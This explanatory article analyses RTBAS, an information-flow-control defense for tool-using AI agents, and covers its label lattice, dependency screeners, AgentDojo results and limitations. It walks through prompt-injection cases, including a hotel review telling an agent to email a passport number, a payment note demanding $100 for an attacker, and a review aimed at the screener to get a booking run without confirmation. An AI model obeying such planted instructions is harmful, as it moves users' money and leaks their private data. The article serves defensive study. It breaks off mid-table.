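# RTBAS: information-flow tracking to defend tool-using LLM agents against prompt injection

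## What problem is RTBAS meant to solve?

RTBAS (Robust Tool-Based Agent Systems) is a security method for AI agents that read email, search the web, book travel or move money on a user's behalf. It tracks where each piece of text in the agent's working history came from and how private it is, then estimates which pieces the next action depends on. It stops for the user's approval only when that action would break a security rule. Seven researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, described the method in a preprint in February 2025. Peter Yong Zhong and Siyuan Chen were joint lead authors.

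RTBAS seems to have stayed a preprint. As of November 2025, the *Siyuan Chen 0007* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, listed only the preprint. The personal website of McKenna McCall, another of the six authors, has entries from 2026 and still lists the paper under "Unpublished Reports and Preprints". A conference or journal version could have come out since those pages were updated.

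### Agents that read and then act

A language model on its own only produces text. A tool-based agent combines the model with a runtime, a program that turns some of that text into actions. The message history starts with the developer's instructions, followed by the user's request. The model reads the whole history and writes zero or more tool calls, such as a hotel search or an email. The runtime executes the calls and appends the results to the history, which the model reads again before writing its next message.

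Appending tool results to the agent's history exposes it to attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model takes in its context as one stream of tokens (word fragments) that may mix several sources. Nothing in the stream reliably separates the user's instruction from a sentence that a stranger left on a web page. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the best-reviewed hotel in Lisbon, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to email the guest's passport number to a certain address before booking. When the review tool returns that review, the instruction enters the history, and the model may follow it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in data that a tool returns, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's.

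The Lisbon example combines two kinds of harm that can also occur separately. Integrity fails when an attacker gets the agent to do something the user did not want, such as sending money or making a reservation. A note planted in a bank transaction could do that without exposing any secret. Confidentiality fails when private data reaches an outsider, which can happen without an attacker. For example, a user might check an account balance and later ask the same agent to send a friend twenty dollars with a friendly note. The balance is still in the history, so the model might mention it. A filter for malicious text would miss this leak because there is no malicious text. RTBAS aims to prevent both harms, which is a good reason to track data rather than look for attacks.

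### What the attacker can and cannot do

RTBAS assumes an attacker with extensive knowledge of the agent but limited access to it. The attacker knows the agent's system instructions, its tools and the instructions for each tool, but cannot see the user's requests, the arguments that the agent passes to its tools, the tools' responses, or the agent's internal state or timing.

The attacker can influence the output of any tool that draws on outside input, but only in ways open to an ordinary user of the underlying application, such as posting a hotel review or emailing the victim. The attacker cannot rewrite a tool's code, intercept traffic between a tool and the agent, or break into the review site's database.

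The threat model also includes only malicious goals that an attacker achieves through the side effects of a tool call, such as sending a message or moving money. It would therefore exclude a fake review that merely persuades the agent to recommend a bad hotel.

### Information-flow control and the lattice

RTBAS adapts information-flow control, a technique about fifty years old. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning wanted computer systems to guarantee that secrets could not move from restricted files into open ones, even through a series of steps that looked harmless. Ordinary access control decides whether a program may open a file, but does little to control where the program sends the contents afterward. Denning assigned a security class to every file, variable or user, specified which classes may flow into which, and defined a system as secure only if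 no sequence of operations can produce a forbidden flow. In information-flow control, data carries labels, anything a program derives from that data inherits them, and the system checks them before allowing an operation.

The model needs a rule for labeling a result computed from two inputs. Denning argued that the result should get the join of the inputs' labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a program may run c := a + b, it must also be allowed to run c := a, since the addition does exactly that when b is zero. So a result's label can never be less restrictive than the label of either input. With this rule, a finite set of labels that has a lowest label and a flow relation that is a partial order (some pairs of labels may be incomparable) forms a lattice, in which every pair has a join.

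Denning framed the examples in terms of secrecy, but the same structure works for integrity: trusted data may flow anywhere, while untrusted data must stay out of places that require trust. The simplest lattice in the RTBAS paper pairs an integrity label with a confidentiality label, which gives four combinations:

- (trusted, public), the least restrictive
- (untrusted, public)
- (trusted, private)
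- (untrusted, private), the most restrictive

Information may flow only to a label that is at least as restrictive about both trust and privacy. This "flows-to" relation is written ⊑. Data labeled (trusted, public) can flow to all four labels, and data labeled (untrusted, private) only to its own. Data cannot flow in either direction between (untrusted, public) and (trusted, private), because the first is more restrictive about trust and the second about privacy.

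Now let the agent in Lisbon write an email that draws on the passport number, which the user supplied, and on the planted review. The join is

(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

The email inherits the label "private" from the passport number and "untrusted" from the review. If the developer allows email to be sent automatically only when it is labeled (trusted, public), the check fails because (untrusted, private) does not flow to (trusted, public), and no one has to determine whether the review is malicious.

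Denning also distinguished explicit flows from implicit ones. Copying a into b is an explicit flow. The statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts out nonzero, creates an implicit flow, because anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. An agent has the same problem when the review causes the model to send an email, even if none of the review's words appear in it.

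Before RTBAS, *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) applied these ideas to language models. Its system labeled information as trusted or untrusted and kept untrusted information away from the model while the model planned its next steps.

### Why cautious labels stop being useful

In an ordinary program, it is usually clear which variables an operation reads. For example, the statement c := a + b does not read d, so d's label does not need to spread to c. In a language model, any input token can influence any output token, so coarse trusted/untrusted labels lead to what DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University lab, calls "taint explosion".

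The safe policy is to give each output the join of every label in the history. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe this as sound but possibly too conservative. Over a long session, it becomes far too conservative. Once the agent has read a single review, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, including its response to an unrelated request to move a meeting. Once it has looked up an account balance, everything is labelled private as well. Each new message then has the most restrictive label in the lattice, so the labels no longer distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. This is known as label creep, the spread of restrictive labels to data and actions that do not depend on restricted data. In May 2026, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still listed the propagation of labels through language models as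 an open problem.

Instead of using labels, an agent could ask the user to confirm every tool call. RTBAS gives the example of OpenAI's GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that can call outside services. Confirmation protects users only as long as they read the requests. Someone who has approved twenty harmless calls in a morning probably won't read the twenty-first carefully, and an agent that needs permission for every search doesn't save much work.

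Hiding all restricted data from the model would prevent leaks and keep it from following planted instructions without interrupting the user, but the agent could not do tasks that require that data. It could not pay for a flight without seeing a credit card number, or choose a hotel by its reviews without reading them. Some tasks, such as summarizing an outsider's web page, consist entirely of handling untrusted text.

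Both remedies treat every step alike, even though paying for the flight depends on the card number and moving the meeting does not depend on the hotel review. A system that could tell these cases apart would need to interrupt the user only for the payment.

### The direct predecessor

Before RTBAS, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues tried to build such a system in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025). Their approach keeps only the labels of the inputs that influenced the output.

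One of their examples shows how it works. A user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns two results: a trusted one that gives about 8.4 million as of 2021, and an untrusted one that gives around 8 million. The model reads both and answers 8.4 million. Under the cautious rule that answer is untrusted. The system now takes away the untrusted result and measures how well the model would have predicted the same answer without it. The measure of utility, U, is negative perplexity, where perplexity is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. The trusted label is acceptable if the loss stays within a tolerance λ:

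U(answer | both results) − U(answer | trusted result only) ≤ λ

If it does, the system runs the model again on the trusted result alone, throws away the original answer, and returns the new one with the label "trusted".

That second run makes the scheme secure. The influence estimate is a heuristic, and an attacker may well be able to fool it. But the system returns an answer from a run in which the model never saw the untrusted result, so a bad estimate can leave the user with a worse answer but cannot let untrusted data through under a trusted label. The scheme also follows the cautious rule, because the output still gets the join of the labels on everything the model read, and in this run the model read less. RTBAS uses the same method when it redacts parts of the history.

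Siddiqui and colleagues tested the estimate on 40 agent conversations that they wrote by hand, 20 of which allowed a more permissive label. Their method found the better label in 17 of the 20 with the smaller of two Llama 2 models (a family that Meta released in 2023) and in 19 with the larger. Asking the model which documents it had used, which takes less compute, found it in 9 and 16 respectively. These conversations are few and simple, with at most two retrieved documents each. A larger test on pairs of news articles had 647 questions for which a better label was possible. The method found it with the smaller model in about 57% of those cases, even when the retrieval step always supplied the relevant articles. In about 23% of the cases where the method loosened the label, it had dropped a source that the answer needed. The news results are probably a better guide to how the method would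 perform on messy real text.

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also make the method less useful without breaking it, by adding unreliable, distracting text that stops the system from ever reaching a better label. The data stays safe, but the user again faces label creep.

Testing each candidate label also takes another model call. RTBAS puts the total at 16 to 64 calls for a typical lattice, but that number depends heavily on what counts as typical. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the number of calls never exceeds the number of labels in the lattice, and that the search is short when there are only two labels. The four-label lattice above would therefore need at most four calls. Larger counts come from finer policies, such as one in which a label records exactly which sources influenced a piece of text. Four sources have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, and six have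 2⁶ = 64. In the stress test by Siddiqui and colleagues, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, which makes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, although the search visits only some of them. Reusing the model's stored computation for the shared part of the prompt also reduces the work needed for each extra call.

Searching over labels requires modest computation for a coarse policy but could require a lot for a detailed one, and an agent would have to repeat the search at every step of a task. RTBAS replaces the search with a single estimate per step, made by a component called the dependency screener.

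## How does RTBAS decide whether a tool call may run?

The dependency screener's estimate determines both what the model may read before its next step and what it may then do without asking. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between the screener, a redactor and a main loop that calls both. All three work on a history that the runtime has split into regions, each with an integrity label and a confidentiality label. A region can be a whole message or a single field of a tool's output, such as the free-text note in a list of payments.

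### One pass through the loop

When the user sends a message, the runtime adds it to the history and takes these steps:

1. It starts from the least restrictive label, (trusted, public), and goes through the regions. Each time the screener judges a region relevant to the agent's next action, the runtime joins that region's label to the running label. Call the final result ℓ.
2. It goes through the history again and puts a blank placeholder in place of every region whose label does not flow to ℓ.
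3. It gives the redacted history to the model, which proposes zero or more tool calls.
4. For each call t, it looks up P(t), the most restrictive label under which the policy lets that call run unattended. If ℓ ⊑ P(t), the call runs. Otherwise the runtime stops and asks the user, and it skips the call if the user refuses.
5. It adds the tool's response to the history under the label ℓ(tool) ⊔ ℓ, where ℓ(tool) is the label that the tool gave the response.

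The runtime then screens and redacts again, and the model writes its reply to the user. The paper's pseudocode generates only one batch of calls per user message, which is too few for a task with several dependent steps. But Zhong and colleagues also say the screener runs before every new message, so the sequence presumably repeats until the model has no more calls to make.

Step 2 hides regions based only on their labels, so irrelevant text can stay visible. If the agent needs one untrusted public web page, ℓ becomes (untrusted, public), and every other untrusted public region in the history stays visible too, including a planted hotel review from an hour earlier. A finer lattice would keep the review hidden while the agent read the page. Zhong and colleagues suggest integrity labels that record the set of sources behind a piece of text, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests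 that a web agent could label text by the site it came from.

Step 5 joins ℓ with the tool's own label for its response because the response can reveal the data that led to the call. Suppose the agent reads a private diary entry about a medical appointment and looks up the clinic online. The clinic's web page is public, but its presence in the history reveals the appointment, so the join gives the page the privacy of the diary entry. RTBAS handles Denning's implicit flows this way. Zhong and colleagues compare ℓ to the label that traditional information-flow control attaches to a program's current position, which reflects the data that brought the program to that line.

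The user's approval lets that one call run, but its result still carries the restrictive label, so a long task built on one untrusted page could prompt several approval requests.

The pseudocode also seems to contain a mistake. Line 16 of the main algorithm produces a redacted history for the model's reply to the user, but line 17 passes the model the unredacted history. Line 17 was probably meant to use the redacted version, since nothing else uses it and the paper defines the reply function as taking redacted messages. Implementing line 17 as printed would create a leak, because the reply could repeat an account balance while labeled (trusted, public), and later steps would treat the balance as public.

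### A planted payment note and a cake recipe

In the paper's opening example, an attacker called Mallory sends the user a small sum on Venmo, a payment app. The user never notices the second paragraph of the payment's description, which contains an instruction to send Mallory money. Later, the agent fetches recent transactions to handle a request from the user. An undefended agent reads the description and sends Mallory $100.

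If we ignore confidentiality, RTBAS lets the agent fetch the transactions without asking for confirmation, because the history so far contains only trusted text from the developer and the user. The description in the response is labeled untrusted, and the screener has to decide whether it matters for the next step.

If the screener judges the description relevant, ℓ becomes untrusted and the description stays visible. The model may well follow the instruction and propose the transfer. But the policy allows transfers without user confirmation only from a trusted context, so the check fails and the runtime asks the user whether to send Mallory $100. If the screener judges the description irrelevant, ℓ stays trusted and the redactor masks the description, so the instruction never reaches the model and can't prompt it to propose the transfer.

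Suppose the user asks the agent to look up recipes for lamington cakes and buy any special ingredients. The agent fetches a recipe page and proposes to buy cocoa powder, icing sugar and desiccated coconut. The page is untrusted, but the user wanted the agent to act on it, and the agent couldn't fulfil the request if the page were hidden. The screener should therefore mark the page relevant, which makes ℓ untrusted, and the runtime should ask the user to confirm before the agent buys anything.

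The policy check can't distinguish this purchase from Mallory's transfer, because in both cases untrusted text influences a call that spends money. The user has to tell them apart. This is easy when one call buys baking ingredients and the other pays a near-stranger, but harder if someone has edited the recipe to name an overpriced brand of coconut. In the pseudocode, the confirmation function receives only the proposed call, not the region that prompted it. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that asking the user lets an attacker target the user's judgment and also causes approval fatigue. They consider tasks like this one, in which untrusted content has to drive an action, the deepest open problem for defenses that control an agent's actions from outside the model.

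### Two ways to estimate relevance

The main algorithm works with any method of judging relevance. Zhong and colleagues built two.

The LM-judge screener is a second language model. The runtime wraps each region in numbered markers, and the judge checks all the regions in one call and lists those that matter for the next step. Its instructions appear in the system message and again at the very end, after the long history. A forced tool call keeps its list in a form the runtime can read. Because the judge runs before the agent writes its message, it has to predict what the agent will need.

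The attention screener looks at what the agent has actually used. The agent first writes a draft of its next message with the whole history in view. The runtime does not carry out the draft. Instead, a small open model processes the history and the draft together, and the screener computes how strongly each token of the draft depends on each token of the history. This needs access to a model's internal weights, which companies do not provide for commercial models such as GPT-4o. For input token i and output token o, the score is

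A(i, o) = L(o, full input) − L(o, input with token i masked)

L is the model's loss on the output token, a measure of how much that token surprises it. Computing the difference directly would mean running the model again for every masked token, so the screener uses a first-order approximation:

A(i, o) ≈ Σ | a(h, l, i, o) × ∂L(o, full input) / ∂a(h, l, i, o) |

The sum runs over every attention head h and layer l. The term a(h, l, i, o) is the attention weight that links the two tokens at that head and layer, and the derivative measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A link adds much to the score only if the weight is large and the loss is sensitive to it. Because of the absolute value, the score measures the size of a token's effect, regardless of whether the token made the output more or less likely.

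The screener then reduces the scores in each region to six numbers. The first is the region's share of the total score, and the second is that share adjusted for length, so that a region does not look important merely because it has many tokens. The other four are the 20th, 50th, 80th and 99th percentiles of the region's scores. A two-layer LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence in order while retaining information from earlier items, takes the regions in order and outputs yes or no for each. Zhong and colleagues trained it on 40 labeled cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks. Once the LSTM has decided, the runtime redacts the history and the agent writes its real message.

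Two case studies on AgentDojo records motivated this design. In one, Zhong and colleagues collected 3,424 pairs of an input argument and a tool call and labeled whether the call depended on the argument, as a flight booking depends on the output of an earlier flight search. They scored each region of the input by its highest attention score, divided by the highest score anywhere in the input. The attention scores came from OPT-125m, a small model with 125 million parameters, although GPT-4o and Claude had produced the tool calls. Between 74% and 86% of unrelated pairs scored below 0.2. Among dependent pairs, 14% scored below 0.2 for GPT-4o's tool calls and 44% for Claude's.

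Attention carries information about dependence, even when a tiny model is used in place of a large one. But a simple cutoff at 0.2 would miss almost half the real dependencies in the Claude records, which may be why the final screener uses several statistics and a trained classifier.

The other case study used 2,416 labeled items to compare attention to the user's prompt with attention to the tool's response. When the agent followed the user, its output drew on both. When it followed an injected instruction, attention shifted heavily toward the tool's response. This is encouraging because a successful injection therefore tends to get its own region marked as relevant. But AgentDojo is older than RTBAS, so nobody wrote its attacks to keep their attention scores low. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) have since described attention scores as a heuristic and reported better results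 with a different measure.

### What happens when the screener is wrong

Both screeners make mistakes. The attention classifier, for instance, reached 81% accuracy on its test data. Zhong and colleagues maintain that such errors "cannot compromise security" because of the redactor, which does the same job as the second run in the scheme by Siddiqui and colleagues. The redactor lets the model read only regions whose labels flow to ℓ, and the runtime gives the model's output the label ℓ. Even a very poor estimate by a screener therefore cannot make the output's label less restrictive than the labels of the text the model read.

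If the screener misses a region that matters, such as the recipe page, ℓ stays trusted and the redactor hides the page. The model then receives a request to buy special ingredients for lamingtons, but no recipe. It may fail to complete the task, or it may order coconut because its training data included lamington recipes. RTBAS would allow that order without asking the user, because the context is trusted. The text of the recipe page would have no part in choosing the ingredients, but the agent might still buy the wrong things, because RTBAS limits who can influence an action and does not check whether the action is correct.

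Suppose instead that the user has asked the agent to pay a friend $20 and the screener needlessly includes Mallory's description. Then ℓ becomes untrusted, and the runtime interrupts the user to confirm a legitimate payment. The mistake also returns Mallory's instruction to the model's context, so the model may propose a second payment. That payment would also require the user's approval, but the protection now depends entirely on the user's attention, which needless questions reduce. Zhong and colleagues count this kind of error as a loss of performance, which seems to understate the harm if users tire as they describe.

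### An injection aimed at the screener

The security argument covers only what the model reads after redaction, not the choice of ℓ. The screener makes that choice after processing the whole history, including the untrusted parts, so text that the redactor later hides can still affect the agent's actions by influencing what gets redacted.

Suppose a user tells the agent to book a certain hotel unless recent reviews mention bedbugs. The reviews are untrusted and relevant, so ℓ should become untrusted and the runtime should ask the user before booking. But the hotel's owner posts a review addressed to the judge, claiming that the next step depends only on the user's message. If the judge accepts this claim, ℓ is trusted and the redactor hides all the reviews, including those that mention bedbugs. The model might notice the blanks and stop. If it tried to book the room instead, the runtime would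 allow the booking without asking the user, because the context is labeled trusted.

This follows from the published algorithm, but it is not a demonstrated attack. Narisetty and colleagues did not test RTBAS, but they make the related point that a model that screens for injections can itself be compromised by one. They describe the check in RTBAS as "mixed" because it involves a model, whereas most of the systems they compare use a deterministic check.

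The attacker would gain much less from this than from an ordinary injection. The owner could not use it to make the agent email a passport number under a trusted label, because the redactor would hide that instruction along with the reviews. The attacker can influence only the choice of ℓ. With four labels, that choice carries at most two bits of information per screening (log₂ 4 = 2). A lattice that tracked six separate sources would allow up to six bits. Finer labels would hide more irrelevant text, but they would also give an attacker more outcomes to choose from.

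An injection can also affect the attention screener, because the agent writes the draft after reading the reviews. But an injection that changes the draft would probably draw attention to its own region, which would raise ℓ to untrusted. The judge lacks this safeguard because a region can influence its answer without being named in it.

Applying Denning's rule strictly would close the gap but bring back label creep. The screener's decision would count as derived from everything the screener read, so every output would get the join of all the labels in the history. Giving the screener only each region's type and label, without its text, would avoid the problem but leave the screener with much less information. Siddiqui and colleagues face the same difficulty, since their system also chooses a label by examining documents that it may then remove.

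### What the guarantee assumes

Even with a perfect screener, RTBAS depends on labels that someone else provides. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that labeling is an open problem and will probably burden developers. They expect tools to label individual fields. For example, an email tool could mark the subject and body as untrusted but the sender as trusted, because a sender's address must follow a strict format. This works for a bare address but would fail if the field also contained the display name, where a sender can write almost anything.

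A region without a label counts as (trusted, public), so a developer who forgets to label a field leaves it unprotected. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabeled documents the most restrictive label instead, which is safer but causes more needless restrictions. Labeling tools correctly is not enough, because a user can paste an attacker's text into a request. Narisetty and colleagues note that systems of this kind generally trust whatever the user types.

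The policy also has to be sound. The developer and the user set it together, and it can depend on a call's arguments as well as on the tool. For example, a transfer to a saved contact could have a looser rule than one to a stranger. If the rule for transfers accepted untrusted contexts, RTBAS would let Mallory's $100 transfer run without asking the user, even if every label were correct.

Finally, tools must not strip labels from data that passes through them. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that sends messages, which may contain private data, and another that reads sent messages and labels them public. The agent could send the user their account balance in a message and later read it back labeled public. Joining the context's label to the tool's response does not help, because the context may be public when the agent reads the message. To prevent this, the reading tool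 would have to treat every sent message as private, or the messaging service would have to store each message's label with its text.

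## What did the authors' own tests find?

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS in early 2025 on two sets of simulated tasks. The first came from AgentDojo and contained prompt-injection attacks. They wrote the second to test for accidental leaks of private data. The only agent model they name is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### How the attack tests worked

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four applications: an office workspace with email, a calendar and cloud files; a Slack team chat; a travel agency; and a bank. Each application has its own user tasks and attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same application gives 629 attack cases.

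| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases | Text labeled untrusted (examples) | Calls that need a trusted context (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Outsiders' transaction notes | Sending money |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Hotel and restaurant reviews | Booking a hotel, sending email |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Web pages, outsiders' messages | Adding a user |
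| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Outsiders' documents in a cloud drive | Updating the calendar |

The user tasks add up to 97, the same number Debenedetti and colleagues give. Zhong and colleagues write 79 in their text, probably with the digits swapped. AgentDojo has grown since then, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) used 949 pairs of tasks and attacks from a later version, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

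Ordinary code scores each run. One function checks the agent's answer and the state of the application to decide whether the user's task succeeded, and another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader because an injection might fool it too.

AgentDojo has no security labels, so Zhong and colleagues added them. They labeled text from outside sources as untrusted wherever it appeared in a tool's output. If a tool had significant side effects or could pass trusted data to the outside world, it could run unattended only from a trusted context. They set the labels for each application as a whole rather than for individual test cases.

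The paper compares RTBAS with an undefended agent and three other defenses. Naive tainting gives each new message the labels of the entire history, the cautious rule that causes label creep. "Redact all" hides every region that is not both trusted and public. Tool Filter comes from AgentDojo. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model lists the tools it needs for the user's task, and the agent loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarize emails keeps the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it, so an instruction to forward a password has no effect.

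Debenedetti and colleagues found that Tool Filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. It can't help when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as in 17% of the cases. It also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. Zhong and colleagues left out three other defenses from the AgentDojo study because they considered Tool Filter the best of the group. One of the three, which repeats the user's request after every tool call, completed more tasks than Tool Filter but let about 28% of attacks through.

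### Which attacks got through

Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped 100% of the attacks that violated their policy. When a proposed call failed the policy check, their test program skipped it without asking anyone to confirm it. This is equivalent to having a user who refuses every request for confirmation.

With a user like that, the result follows almost directly from the design. Once the model has read an injection in untrusted text, its context is untrusted, and the program skips the harmful call. The test does show that the implementation worked and that the labels covered the places where AgentDojo puts its attacks. It is a weak test of the screeners, because naive tainting should block the same calls. The utility results are a better test, because the screeners are there to preserve utility.

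RTBAS missed one workspace case. Text written by the user contained a possible injection, and RTBAS did not track it because the labels marked the user's text as trusted. Zhong and colleagues call this dependence on correct labels a major limitation of any information-flow defense. The case also makes their abstract's claim that RTBAS "prevents all targeted attacks" slightly too strong.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes four other information-flow systems that all leave the same few AgentDojo cases counted as successful attacks. In one, the user asks the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker has altered. In another, the agent only quotes hotel reviews, and the scoring code mistakes the quotation for a successful attack. The case RTBAS missed was in a different suite, but it resembles the payment case in that the attacker's text arrived through something the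 user had endorsed.

AgentDojo's attack score can also make a defense look worse than it is. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the score counts some attacks as successful even though the defense blocks the agent's malicious call.

The attacks were also fixed in advance, which is a bigger problem. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, against undefended GPT-4o, an injection that began with "TODO" succeeded in under 4% of cases, while one that posed as an important message from the user succeeded in about 48%. Zhong and colleagues do not say which wording they used. Nobody designed these attacks to target RTBAS, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a weak defense that stops any specific attack.

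RTBAS should withstand newly worded injections better than most defenses, because its policy check doesn't depend on recognizing an injection. But AgentDojo contains no injections aimed at the screener.

### How many tasks the agent still completed

Under attack, RTBAS completed almost as many user tasks as the undefended agent, with a loss of less than 1% using the LM-judge screener and 3% using the attention screener. Without an attack, the losses were larger, at 10% and 7.4% respectively. These figures are presumably percentage points. The abstract gives a single figure of 2% for the loss under attack, and the conclusion gives "less than 2%", but the conclusion's figure is true only of the LM judge.

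RTBAS lowers performance less under attack because the undefended agent also does worse then. In the tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks normally but only 50% when the data contained injections. RTBAS presumably recovers some of the difference by hiding injections from the model, which offsets most of what it loses by hiding useful text and skipping legitimate calls. Most users are not under attack most of the time, so the losses of 10% and 7.4% are a better guide to how RTBAS would affect them.

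The losses varied widely between suites. Without attacks, RTBAS beat the undefended agent by 5% on average in the travel and workspace suites. These contain 60 of the 97 user tasks, so the gain amounts to about three tasks and could be chance. The overall loss therefore came entirely from the other two suites, Slack and banking, where it averaged roughly 30 points if the overall figure gives every user task equal weight.

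In Slack, RTBAS completed only 33% of tasks with the attention screener and 22% with the LM judge. The suite has 21 tasks, so the gap between the screeners is two or three tasks. One user task shows why the rates are low. The user asks the agent to invite Dora to Slack and says that her email address is on her website. If the screener marks the website as relevant, the context becomes untrusted and the test program skips the invitation. If the screener marks it as irrelevant, the redactor hides the page and the agent has no address to use. The task fails either way unless a user can approve the call.

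Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe and think they should require confirmation. They say the same about posting a summary of a web page in a channel, because the summary could carry an injection and spread it like a virus. That seems right, but Slack is also the suite where the undefended agent was most vulnerable, with a 92% attack success rate in tests by Debenedetti and colleagues. The users who most need protection would therefore have to answer the most confirmation requests.

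Zhong and colleagues point out that real users could approve legitimate calls, so RTBAS would probably complete more tasks in practice than in this test. But a user asked to approve invitations like Dora's could also approve one from an attacker. RTBAS would reach the higher utility and keep its perfect security score only if the user judged every request correctly.

Tool Filter did surprisingly well. It slightly increased utility without attacks, perhaps because choosing the tools first makes the model plan. Someone who expected only attacks like AgentDojo's could reasonably prefer it, since it lets through about one attack in thirteen and doesn't reduce task completion. The case for RTBAS is stronger when the user's task requires a dangerous tool, because Tool Filter has to leave that tool available, while RTBAS can still check each call.

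AgentDojo may also understate the benefit of selective labels. Each case has one user request and a fresh history, with an average of about 9 to 16 messages. The benchmark therefore can't test whether RTBAS keeps a hotel review from restricting an unrelated request an hour later, which is a large part of RTBAS's purpose. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDojo doesn't cover longer sessions, in which an injection could also tell the agent to wait until a later task gives it the right tools.

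The attention screener's results need extra caution because Zhong and colleagues evaluated it on AgentDojo, which also supplied the 40 cases for its classifier. They don't say whether they removed those cases from the evaluation. Even if they did, the remaining cases use the same tools and similar data. When Xu, Li and colleagues retrained this classifier on prompts from other software for *Sightline* (2026), it found only 42% to 77% of the cases in which an output demonstrably copied a value from the input. The LM judge needed no training, so its AgentDojo results don't have this problem.

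### Accidental leaks of private data

Zhong and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark for privacy leaks by tool-based agents, so they wrote 37 tasks by hand. Twelve involve payments on Venmo, 12 booking flights, and 13 shopping on Amazon. Each task begins with an earlier conversation, which may contain private data such as an account balance, a passport number or past orders. The user then makes a new request that takes one or more tool calls. Even the tasks that don't need private data have some in the history, so a system that reacts to its mere presence will ask needless questions.

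For each tool call, a person decided whether the agent should have asked the user first. Zhong and colleagues compared RTBAS with a system that hides all private data and never asks, and with one that asks every time, as OpenAI's GPTs do. The percentages they report correspond to whole numbers of tasks:

| System | Tasks with a needless question (false positives) | Tasks with a missing question (false negatives) |
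|---|---|---|
| Hide everything, never ask | 0 | 19 of 37 (51.4%) |
| Ask every time | 11 of 37 (29.7%) | 0 |
| RTBAS with LM judge | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) |
| RTBAS with attention screener | 6 of 37 (16.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) |

The paper swaps the definitions of false positives and false negatives. It defines a false positive as a failure to detect a leak, but under that definition the system that asks every time would have missed leaks in 30% of tasks. The numbers make sense only with the usual meanings, which the table uses.

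A needless question takes some of the user's time and attention. A missing question should usually make the agent fail at the task or do it incorrectly, rather than leak private data, because the RTBAS redactor hides any private region that the screener overlooks. For example, an agent that should have asked for permission to use a credit card may instead try to book the flight without the card number. The booking then fails or is incorrect, but the number stays private as long as its label is correct.

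The percentages also understate how often the systems failed to ask a question when one was needed. This was the case in 19 tasks. The system that never asks missed all 19, and RTBAS missed 4, or about 21%. With the LM judge, two of the four were in payments, one was in flights and one was in shopping.

The figure of 11 needless questions for the system that asks every time is puzzling. Only 19 of the 37 tasks needed a question, so a system that always asks should have asked needlessly in the other 18, unless some of them involved no tool calls. Zhong and colleagues also describe this system as asking whenever there is private data in the context, which is a weaker rule. A system that asked about every call might therefore have done worse than the table shows, and RTBAS would look better by comparison.

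The share of tasks completed depended heavily on the user's answers. If the user refused every flagged call, the agent completed 40% of tasks with the LM judge and 43% with the attention screener, a difference of one task. The system that hides everything completed 35%. The system that asks every time completed none if the user always refused and 91% if the user always agreed.

Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS has a utility of 83% with the LM judge and 75% with the attention screener when the user allows every call. These figures seem to cover only the payment tasks, since they match 10 and 9 out of 12. The same passage gives 83% for the system that asks the user every time, although its overall utility is 91%. RTBAS completed 53% of the shopping tasks without asking the user anything, because searching for and recommending products often requires no private data.

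The abstract describes the privacy results as "near-oracle", where the oracle is a human expert who makes the tool calls and decides when to ask. The term fits the utility results, since RTBAS completed only one fewer of the 15 tasks than the expert. It failed that task because the screener treated an old booking as relevant to a new flight search. The term fits the detection results less well, because the LM judge made three errors of one kind and four of the other in 37 tasks.

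All these figures assume that the user always refuses or always agrees. Real people do neither, and Zhong and colleagues did not test the system with real users. Part of their case for RTBAS is that people who see fewer questions will read them more carefully. That is plausible, but the experiments measure only how often a question is needless, and the tasks come from the people who designed the system.

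A further test checked whether RTBAS could identify which kinds of private data a call would reveal. This matters because someone willing to give an airline a credit card number might not want to share a social security number. The LM judge got the exact set of categories right for 70% of calls, and the attention screener for 57.3%. (The paper labels both columns "LLM Judge", but the text makes it fairly clear which is which.) Assuming that every call reveals every secret was right 56.7% of the time, so the attention screener barely improved on that, and it asked twice as many needless questions as the LM judge. This is some evidence that the screener generalizes poorly beyond AgentDojo, although different results on a few tasks would change that conclusion.

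### Time and money

Zhong and colleagues measured overhead on the user tasks in the banking suite. RTBAS roughly doubled the time, the number of tokens and the price:

| System | Time per task | Tokens per task | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 4.4 seconds | 2,710 | $0.015 |
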